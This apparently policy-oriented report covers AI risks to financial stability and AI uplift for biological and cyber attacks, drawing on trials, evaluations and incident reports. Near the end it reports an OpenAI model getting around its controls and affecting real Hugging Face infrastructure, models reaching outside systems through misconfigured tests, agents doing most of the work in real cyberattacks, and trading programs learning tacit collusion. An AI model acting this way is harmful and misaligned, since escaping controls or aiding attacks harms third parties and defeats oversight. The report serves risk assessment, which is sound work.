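Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* why having more firms does not solve the problem. They study AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as make predictions. If many firms make independent mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out, but if the firms' agents all run on one underlying model, part of each mistake is common to all of them. Under the standard portfolio formula, when firms' losses have a correlation of 0.2, the volatility of the average loss never falls below about 45 per cent of a single firm's, however many firms there are.

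Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the worst losses and conclude that regulators must limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring will not remove the common part. Their argument about shared mistakes is persuasive, but their stronger claim, that no monitoring can help against irreversible harm, follows largely from assuming that a reviewer cannot stop the harmful action in time. They also do not establish how large the common part is in real markets.

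### Selling faster than people can intervene

Danielsson and Uthemann reduce a trading program's choice in a crisis to running or staying. If the program classifies a shock as minor, it does best by holding on or buying cheaply, which steadies the market. If it classifies the shock as a threat to the firm's survival, it does best by selling before anyone else, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Human traders face the same choice, but programs can act on it almost at once, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. An AI system might sell a bank's holdings before the bank's managers could take a call from the head of the central bank, who in earlier crises could persuade rivals to hold back together.

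The programs may also make their worst judgments during a crisis, because they have few past crises to learn from. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis only about one year in 43, and each crisis differs from the last. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore predict that markets will be calmer most of the time but that rare losses will be more extreme. Their paper gives reasons for this prediction but does not measure either effect.

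The US flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how fast simple programs can interact. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent during the afternoon and recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund company had started a program to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its selling rate on trading volume in the previous minute and ignored price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly passed them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No bank failed, so this was not a systemic crisis, but it happened too fast for any person to follow.

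China's quantitative funds, which trade on statistical models, had a slower and more expensive episode in February 2024. Many had bought shares in small companies and hedged by selling index futures, and some had borrowed heavily to do so. When small companies' shares fell, the funds had to sell the same holdings at the same time. State-backed investors at first bought mainly large companies' shares, so the funds' hedges did not offset their losses. On 19 February one firm, Lingjun Investment, sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the market opening, and the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred it from trading for three days. As in the fire-sale example, the causes were borrowed money and many funds holding the same positions, neither of which requires a capable AI agent.

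Authorities stopped both episodes with domestic tools. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a kill switch, which turns a program off, would work as well on future AI systems, because other parts of the market may depend on those systems and nobody can predict how they would respond to a shutdown. They prefer central bank support that starts automatically at a price announced in advance. If the central bank reliably steps in at that price, a strategy that makes money only if prices fall further becomes worthless. But firms may take greater risks when they know help is coming.

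They also want supervisors to run their own AI systems that can query banks' systems about how they would respond to a given shock. Banks could manipulate their answers, for example by threatening to sell assets unless the authorities rescue them, though a supervisor could put the same question to several banks and compare the answers.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Programs that compete for profit can learn to stop competing. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with several informed speculators, noise traders who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, investors who respond only to price, and a market maker who sets the price. Each speculator is a simple reinforcement-learning program. It keeps a table of the estimated profit from each order size in each situation, usually picks the order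 with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. The programs cannot communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

If the speculators compete fully, each trades aggressively on its information, and their combined orders move the price until little profit remains. If they all trade less aggressively, they can share a monopolist's profit. Dou and colleagues scored profits on a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. In 1,000 runs at each level of noise, the average score was always between 0 and 1.

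The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little noise, the price revealed whether anyone had traded aggressively. The programs learned to hold back while prices moved moderately and to trade aggressively after a large move, which punished everyone and so discouraged cheating. When there was a lot of noise, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck. The program then gave that action a low score and tried it too rarely to correct the score. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

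In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the abstract of the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement or intent. Whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion, it comes at other investors' expense, and Dou and colleagues note that antitrust law largely fails to cover it because the law focuses on communication or shared intent.

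The connection to a financial crisis is indirect. Collusion in the simulations made prices less accurate and markets less liquid, so a given order moved the price further. A less liquid market has a higher k in the fire-sale example, so an outside shock would do more damage. More competing speculators would weaken the collusion that depends on punishment. The effect may also be hard to reproduce outside a simulation. All the programs used the same algorithm and settings, and they took between about 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to stabilize, far longer than conditions in any real market stay constant.

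### Dependence on a few suppliers

A shared supplier can disrupt the financial system even if no program trades badly. Banks rent computing from a few cloud companies and increasingly get AI models from a few developers. An outage, a faulty update or a sudden withdrawal of service would hit many banks at once. If two banks had both stopped working, customers of one could not turn to the other, and firms waiting for payments might miss their own.

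In July 2024, a faulty security update from the company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. No attack or AI was involved, but the incident gives some idea of how far one supplier's error can spread. Firms recovered because CrowdStrike withdrew the update and staff could repair machines by hand. Recovering from a faulty AI model would be harder if a bank had built its credit or fraud decisions around that model and had no staff or second supplier to take over.

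The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, identified this dependence as a key weakness in 2024. A year later, it urged authorities to monitor it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). In the same report, the FSB found that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking AI's risks to the financial system and still short of data, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025).

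### Rumours and bank runs

A bank lends for years at a time but promises depositors their money on demand. It keeps only part of that money in cash, so even a sound bank can fail if too many customers withdraw at once. Rumours have started such runs for centuries, and AI makes it cheap to produce convincing posts, forged documents and imitations of a chief executive's voice, and to adapt them to different groups of customers.

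Withdrawals have also become faster. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). That run happened without AI and began with real losses on the bank's bonds. A false story with no such losses behind it is easier to correct. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes until officials denied it. A rumour about a bank that already looks weak would be much harder to dispel.

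AI agents might one day manage deposits for their owners, and Fu and colleagues tested how language models behave in that role. Fifteen simulated depositors had twelve rounds in which to stay or withdraw. The bank could survive if they stayed, but withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a discount, which weakened it for everyone who remained. Across 35 runs, five for each of seven models, the bank failed 77 per cent of the time, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. When depositors could form a coalition whose members bound themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent. The coalitions worked best when they formed early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

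The 77 per cent figure is not a forecast for real banks. Fu and colleagues set the simulated bank near the point where it could either survive or fail. The agents could not communicate in the basic version, and all the depositors in any one simulation used the same model. But the experiment shows that a language model can act sensibly for its own client and still help to bring down a bank that could have survived.

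The usual remedies for a bank run would still apply. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in the United States and 500,000 yuan in China, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. Insurance does little to reassure companies with deposits above the limit, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were such companies.

### Attacks on banks and payment systems

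A cyberattack could stop a bank from making payments or destroy its records, and frontier models can already do part of an attacker's work (see the next section). The direct damage may be limited to one bank, but it becomes systemic if other banks stop sending that bank money, if the attack disables a payment system they all use, or if customers of other banks conclude that theirs could be next.

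Nagaraj and Lee separate accidents from attacks because an attacker chooses the target. If many banks use one model or supplier, the gain from breaking into it grows with the number of banks, while the cost of the attack may stay the same. Each bank also has too little reason to protect itself, because it pays the whole cost of better security but part of the benefit goes to other banks that an intruder would have reached through it. This is an argument for regulation even when every bank acts sensibly.

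Banks can also use AI to find flaws in their own software and repair them before attackers exploit them. But they must test repairs before installing them on systems that cannot stop working. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, noted that frontier AI could shorten the time firms have to fix a weakness. If attackers exploit a flaw before the bank fixes it, containing the attack depends mostly on preparation, including backups the intruder cannot reach, a second route for urgent payments, and rules for delaying settlement while the bank recovers.

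### The evidence that AI could calm markets

People who worry about AI traders often assume that they will copy one another more than human traders do. Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint that was right 70 per cent of the time, could see earlier trades, and then chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results.

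The models followed their private hints in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They ignored the hints and traded on the pattern of earlier orders in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the humans. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd. If bubbles come from people following each other, traders like these should produce fewer bubbles.

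The models' independence was partly a mistake, however, because they tended to ignore what earlier trades revealed. One bought the asset at 15.52 despite a bad hint because it reasoned that the hint alone implied a value of 30, although a string of sales by others suggested that the asset was worthless. Hansen and Lee then told the models when following the crowd was profitable. In one version of the game, following the crowd was the profitable choice in about 82 per cent of decisions, and the models now did so in 47 per cent. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. A trading firm would presumably choose the instructions that earned more, so the models might not act as independently in commercial use. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

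Variety among models could also steady markets, because prices move less and k stays low when one model buys what another sells. There is good evidence that models trade differently. In Alpha Arena, a two-week contest, frontier models traded US technology shares and made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Claude, make me rich*. The experiments in *Machine Spirits* (2026) also found a wide range of trading behaviour across models.

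But traders who differ do not necessarily calm a market, since some may be speculators. *Machine Spirits* points out that earlier findings of stability came from experiments with little variety among the agents, so those findings may not hold for a mixed population. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put language models into a classic experiment that reliably produces bubbles among people, and the models reproduced familiar human patterns. It also found that changing the models' instructions could steady the market, which would give regulators a tool they do not have with human traders.

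The type of AI may matter as much as the variety. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues from the Bundesbank, the European Central Bank and two universities, compared simple learning programs with language models as investors in a mutual fund. Investors who leave such a fund early get full value, and those who stay bear the cost of the hurried sales. For example, if the fund must sell 1.2 of assets to raise 1 in cash and half the investors leave, each remaining share is worth only 0.8 of its original value. The paper found that the learning programs left too often when the fund's investments could default. After a few bad losses from staying, they avoided staying even when it would have been profitable.

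The language models stayed closer to the theoretical prediction. When either a full run or no run was possible, models given identical instructions formed different expectations of what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed. Partial withdrawals are less dangerous than a full run, but harder for a supervisor to predict. Timing probably explains part of the difference from Fu and colleagues' experiment, in which banks failed. Investors in the fund experiment each decided once, while the bank's depositors could watch its position worsen and respond over twelve rounds. The calming effect appears in some of these experiments, but it depends on the rules of the game and the instructions the models receive.

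### What financial authorities concluded

Official assessments have shifted since Sullivan wrote his essay. Earlier assessments dealt largely with trading. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI could improve risk management and make markets more liquid, but also make them faster and more opaque under stress. It recommended that authorities review their trading halts and margin rules.

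Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (quoted in Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). His colleague Lisa Cook said that November that using generative AI in trading could "both increase and decrease financial stability" (Federal Reserve, 2025).

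The Bank of England's April 2025 study covered banks' and insurers' own decisions, financial markets, AI suppliers and cyberattacks, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. A year later, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank told Parliament that financial firms had apparently not yet adopted the more advanced forms of AI. If that is right, the trading dangers were still mostly ahead. But the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the Bank's committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The Bank was also running simulations focused on herding, partly to answer a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to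 Financial System* (2026).

The emphasis had changed by the summer of 2026. In its July stability report, the Bank of England warned of a possible bubble in share prices, greater vulnerability to cyberattacks, and the complex and opaque debts of AI companies (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*). At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern (Financial Stability Board, 2026, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*). He also warned that investors' borrowing, high valuations and optimism about AI could together amplify a market correction.

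A bubble in AI shares is a separate danger from AI-run trading. If investors have borrowed to buy the shares, a fall in price can force them to sell, which pushes the price down further, even if people make every trade. The authorities now treat cyberattacks and overvalued AI investments as the more immediate dangers, while the crash Sullivan described depends on a form of trading that firms are only beginning to adopt.

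### How a shock would cross between the two economies

China's capital controls would slow a panic, but a recession in one country would still reach the other through trade. Four other routes are more direct.

The same news can lead investors to reassess companies in both countries, even with controls on moving money between them. On 27 January 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. It was the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. No crisis followed, but if more AI shares were bought with borrowed money, as Bailey describes, a similar surprise could force sales well beyond one company.

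A crisis could also spread through dollar funding. Chinese banks and companies borrow dollars outside China, and a panic in New York could leave them unable to renew those loans. The Federal Reserve has arrangements to lend dollars to five other central banks, including those of Japan and the euro area, but not to China's. China could raise dollars by selling some of its large holdings of US government bonds, but a hurried sale would spread the stress back to the American market. Hong Kong is exposed to both the US and mainland China, because foreign and mainland investors trade Chinese shares there and its currency is tied to the dollar.

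A cyberattack can spread between the Chinese and American financial systems through a single firm. In November 2023, a week before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, criminals working for neither government used ransomware against the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the country's largest bank. The brokerage helped clients trade US government bonds. It lost access to its own systems, could not settle some trades normally, and for a time owed the American bank BNY Mellon about $9 billion. ICBC put new capital into the brokerage, and the bond market kept working. A more capable group could have done enough damage that the two governments needed each other's help within hours.

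Shared technology is the least certain of the four. Leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China, so an outage at one of them would be unlikely to stop Chinese banks. But firms in both countries can download the same open-weight model, and a hidden flaw in a popular one could cause similar mistakes in both countries or give attackers the same way in.

### What multilateral bodies already cover

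Bailey wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). This supports international cooperation, but not necessarily talks between two countries. The FSB already brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China. Other bodies write standards for banks, securities markets and payment systems. A bilateral rule on automated trading would leave out the other large financial centres.

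This objection is strong for trading, suppliers and bank runs, because those problems call for common standards, shared data and better supervision, which the multilateral bodies exist to provide. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) opened a consultation on good practices for financial firms that adopt AI. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also states that the FSB's decisions are not binding. A bilateral agreement would be no easier to enforce, so this weakness alone does not justify one.

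The FSB's mandate is a more serious limit, because its members supervise banks, markets and insurers, and most companies that build frontier models are not financial firms. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models, but the FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate and expertise. According to Seers of Reuters, Bailey told the G20 that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments can do more to manage deployment than the other members combined.

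The other gap is speed. A committee of 24 jurisdictions is a poor place to report an attack that is still under way, particularly when the victim does not want its weaknesses known. Two governments can warn each other privately, and the US Treasury and China's central bank had already exchanged a list of contacts for financial emergencies in 2024. The case for bilateral talks is therefore much stronger for attacks on banks than for Sullivan's trading crash scenario. It depends on what AI models can help an attacker do and who can obtain them.

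## How AI could help small groups seeking biological or cyber weapons

The evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because an attack on a computer network takes place entirely on computers and an AI model can carry out much of it. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and skilled people, so a model mostly gives advice.

For both biological and cyber weapons, researchers try to measure uplift, the advantage a model gives over other available tools. Repeating a published fact gives little uplift, even if the fact is dangerous. A model gives more when it picks out the right fact among many wrong ones, spots a user's mistake or does the work itself.

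### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest way to test a model's abilities is to ask it and human experts the same specialist questions. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that people with doctorates or similar experience scored about 40 per cent on its biology questions. A model first beat that score in 2024, and by December 2025 the best models exceeded it by up to 60 per cent, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such tests measure a model's knowledge, but they cannot show whether an untrained person would know what to ask or could follow the answer in a laboratory.

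In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, try to get around its safeguards and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. They can find dangerous help that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the result depends on their judgment, and an expert may extract answers that a beginner would not think to ask for.

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group a model and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. The risk ratio is the first group's success rate divided by the second's. If 20 per cent succeed with a model and 10 per cent without, the ratio is 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, explains that national laws and the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons prevent researchers from testing people on actual weapons work. Researchers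 instead use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

AI can multiply a group's chance of success and still leave that chance low. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of making a workable plan and a 1 per cent chance of completing everything that follows, so its overall chance of success is 0.2 per cent. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would raise the overall chance fivefold, but only to 1 per cent, and more help with planning could not raise it further. The number of groups also matters. If 100 such groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 18 to 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for real groups.

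In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, though none had proof that they would. Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which a model without safeguards gave participants substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. But earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, too few to estimate precisely how much a model helps.

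### What a biological attack requires

Broadly, a group would have to plan an attack, obtain biological material and equipment, produce a harmful agent and release it, all without being caught. Some of the obstacles are gaps in knowledge that AI models can help with, such as not understanding the scientific literature or not knowing why an experiment failed. Models can also explain how laboratories buy supplies, but they cannot provide a laboratory, regulated material or a private place to work.

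The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much these other obstacles can matter. It had money, premises and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway. A chatbot might have corrected some of the cult's scientific mistakes, but nobody can say whether its biological attacks would then have succeeded.

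The obstacle that specialists dispute most is practical skill, which they call tacit knowledge because it is learned by doing the work and is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure liquids accurately in a few days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think that some harmful outcomes do not require it and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience.

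Schools and universities teach basic laboratory skills to large numbers of people every year, but most of those students have teachers and a stocked laboratory, and do not have to hide what they are doing. Researchers could use trials to find out whether an AI model can take the teacher's place.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that resemble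 steps in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Almost nobody did, and the models made no clear difference.

| Share completing the central tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
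| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The risk ratio was 0.79, meaning that people with access to models succeeded slightly less often, but with only nine successes in total, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with success this rare, a trial of their size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

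The models seemed to help with smaller steps. About 69 per cent of people with a model learned to keep a cell culture growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that a chatbot can only describe.

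Some commentators took the weak result as evidence that tacit knowledge keeps novices out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. One of the five tasks began with a design stage that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the participants who used a model as passing this stage, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, so hands-on work looked like the main difficulty.

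But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a design that could have worked. The 12 who finished were 41 per cent of that group. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so the researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. They acknowledge that people with the wrong design might have failed at the lab work even with a workable one. Their work explains part of an old result, but a new laboratory trial would have to confirm their prediction.

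Novices gained far more from the same generation of models when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as philosophy and English and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one long task, either with or without them.

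The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With models, they also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nine in ten said that safeguards gave them little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

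Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar effect on planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. The institute then checked the plans in a real laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a score on a written test. The result still measures the quality of the plans, not whether non-experts could carry them out.

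The trials show that models from 2025 gave novices substantial help with knowledge and planning, but at most modest help with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues made the laboratory work easier than it would be for an attacker. They provided the laboratory and all the supplies, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into a complete project. However, the models were more than a year old by the time SecureBio reviewed the trial, and newer models had improved at the stage where much of the bad advice had caused problems.

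### Why cyberattacks are easier to automate

A typical cyberattack also has stages. The attacker picks a target, finds a flaw in its software, writes code to take advantage of the flaw (an exploit), and then moves through the network to steal or destroy data. A model connected to the right tools can attempt every stage itself. The attack needs no regulated material, and the model can learn from a vast amount of published computer code.

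AI gets quicker feedback in cyber attacks than in biology. An exploit either works or fails, often within seconds, so a model can check its own work and try again. A failed biology experiment can take weeks, and the result may not show what went wrong. Attackers can also run many copies of a model against many targets at once. If an attack works on only 3 per cent of networks, a gang that tries 1,000 networks can expect about 30 successes.

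Long attacks are harder because every step has to work. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with 90 per cent reliability, and the steps are independent, it finishes the attack only about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 19 per cent at 95 per cent reliability and 72 per cent at 99 per cent reliability. These figures are approximate because real models can sometimes recover from a failed step, but they show why modest gains in reliability can allow a model that previously only helped with attacks to complete them.

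At the start of 2026, models had not reached that point. The *International AI Safety Report* described systems that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. People still broke the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when something went wrong. The report recorded no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish.

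### Mythos and the response to it

Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected firms and software projects access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of them. In cyber ranges, a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human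 expert 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates a site with industrial control equipment.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The last row comes from tests that Shah reported in May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched the first version of Mythos within weeks. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) interpreted this to mean that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

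Specialists disagreed about how large a jump Mythos was. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that the later version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, considered both models to be in line with past progress.

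The AI Security Institute measures how long a task AI models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Two new models then did much better than the estimate implied, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute could not tell whether the results were a single jump or part of a faster trend.

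Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. The evidence that it was better at finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools they already had.

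This distinction matters for defence because an attacker with good exploits can attack before organisations install a patch. Epoch AI therefore expects that wide access to such models would force everyone to patch software much faster or accept more successful attacks.

Less is public about American government tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of the British institute, compared American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. The US government also plans a benchmark, but it is unlikely to settle any public argument because it will be classified.

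### What AI has already done for states and for small groups

Criminals as well as governments can benefit from using AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a larger campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic said its models had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people had stepped in only at critical decisions. Some of the attempted break-ins succeeded, but most failed.

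Both cases became known because the attackers used a company's own service, where its staff could see the activity. Companies do not have this view when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. The best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in 2025. The AI Security Institute has since found a narrower gap, though it did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos.

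Anthropic's next report on misuse, from September 2026, covered cases from the previous nine months. The attackers included spyware companies, politically motivated individuals and propaganda groups working for states. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's claim that lone individuals could now pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic markets its safety work as well as its AI models, so it has an interest in being seen to stop misuse, but it also published samples of the malicious code and requests, which other specialists can examine.

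A state already has skilled hackers, intelligence about its targets and time to wait for an opportunity, so it uses AI mainly to attack more organisations with the same staff. A small group may have no members with some of the skills it needs, but it can use a model to do that work. Its attacks may still be less sophisticated than a state's, but they could seriously damage a hospital or bank with poor defences.

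Biology is different because a state's advantages are physical. It can run a secure laboratory, employ experienced scientists and obtain materials that suppliers would not sell to a stranger. All five biological cases in the September report involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). One involved a foreign military laboratory studying a mosquito-borne virus (Barmann 2026, *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*). Ortutay describes a blocked request, possibly from the same case, for help applying for a grant to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such work can have a legitimate purpose, and a request for help does not prove that someone intends to build a weapon.

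The *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether AI mostly makes experts more efficient or turns novices into capable attackers. These five cases fit the first view, as none involves terrorists with no scientific training. But they all come from one company, so they cannot rule out that such groups are trying, especially with another model. Specialised design tools probably favour experts for now. In one experiment, researchers used such a tool to design a substantially new virus, which infects only bacteria, but they already knew how to make and test it. Chat interfaces are making these tools easier for others to operate.

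### How well tests predict attacks

There is good evidence from both fields for doubting that tests predict much. In biology, models that beat most virologists on written questions did not help novices complete the central tasks in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, the British ranges had no staff watching for intruders, and models were not penalized for triggering alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Others have noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe followed.

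For cybersecurity, the counterargument is that many real networks are also small and weakly defended, and criminals can choose the easiest target. The tests may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, and an attacker could pay for more computing power. Other researchers have given models extra tools and found abilities that the developers' tests had missed.

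Some accidents in 2026 showed that a model's abilities can carry over from tests to real networks. In July Anthropic described three cases in which a badly configured test had let its models reach and affect other people's systems. In August OpenAI described one in which a model had got around its controls and affected real infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, the companies involved were not prepared for an attack. In the July system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI wrote that the model could not yet complete an entire attack on a well-defended target alone.

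People who think the biology tests should cause more alarm reply that written questions predicted poorly in 2025 partly because the models gave bad advice. If newer models give good advice, written scores could become a better guide. But good advice would remove only one obstacle. The trials have not tested whether a novice could equip a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention and complete a project. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran its own pilot with untrained employees for a similar reason. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains that, for people without training, lack of skill is often a greater barrier than lack of knowledge.

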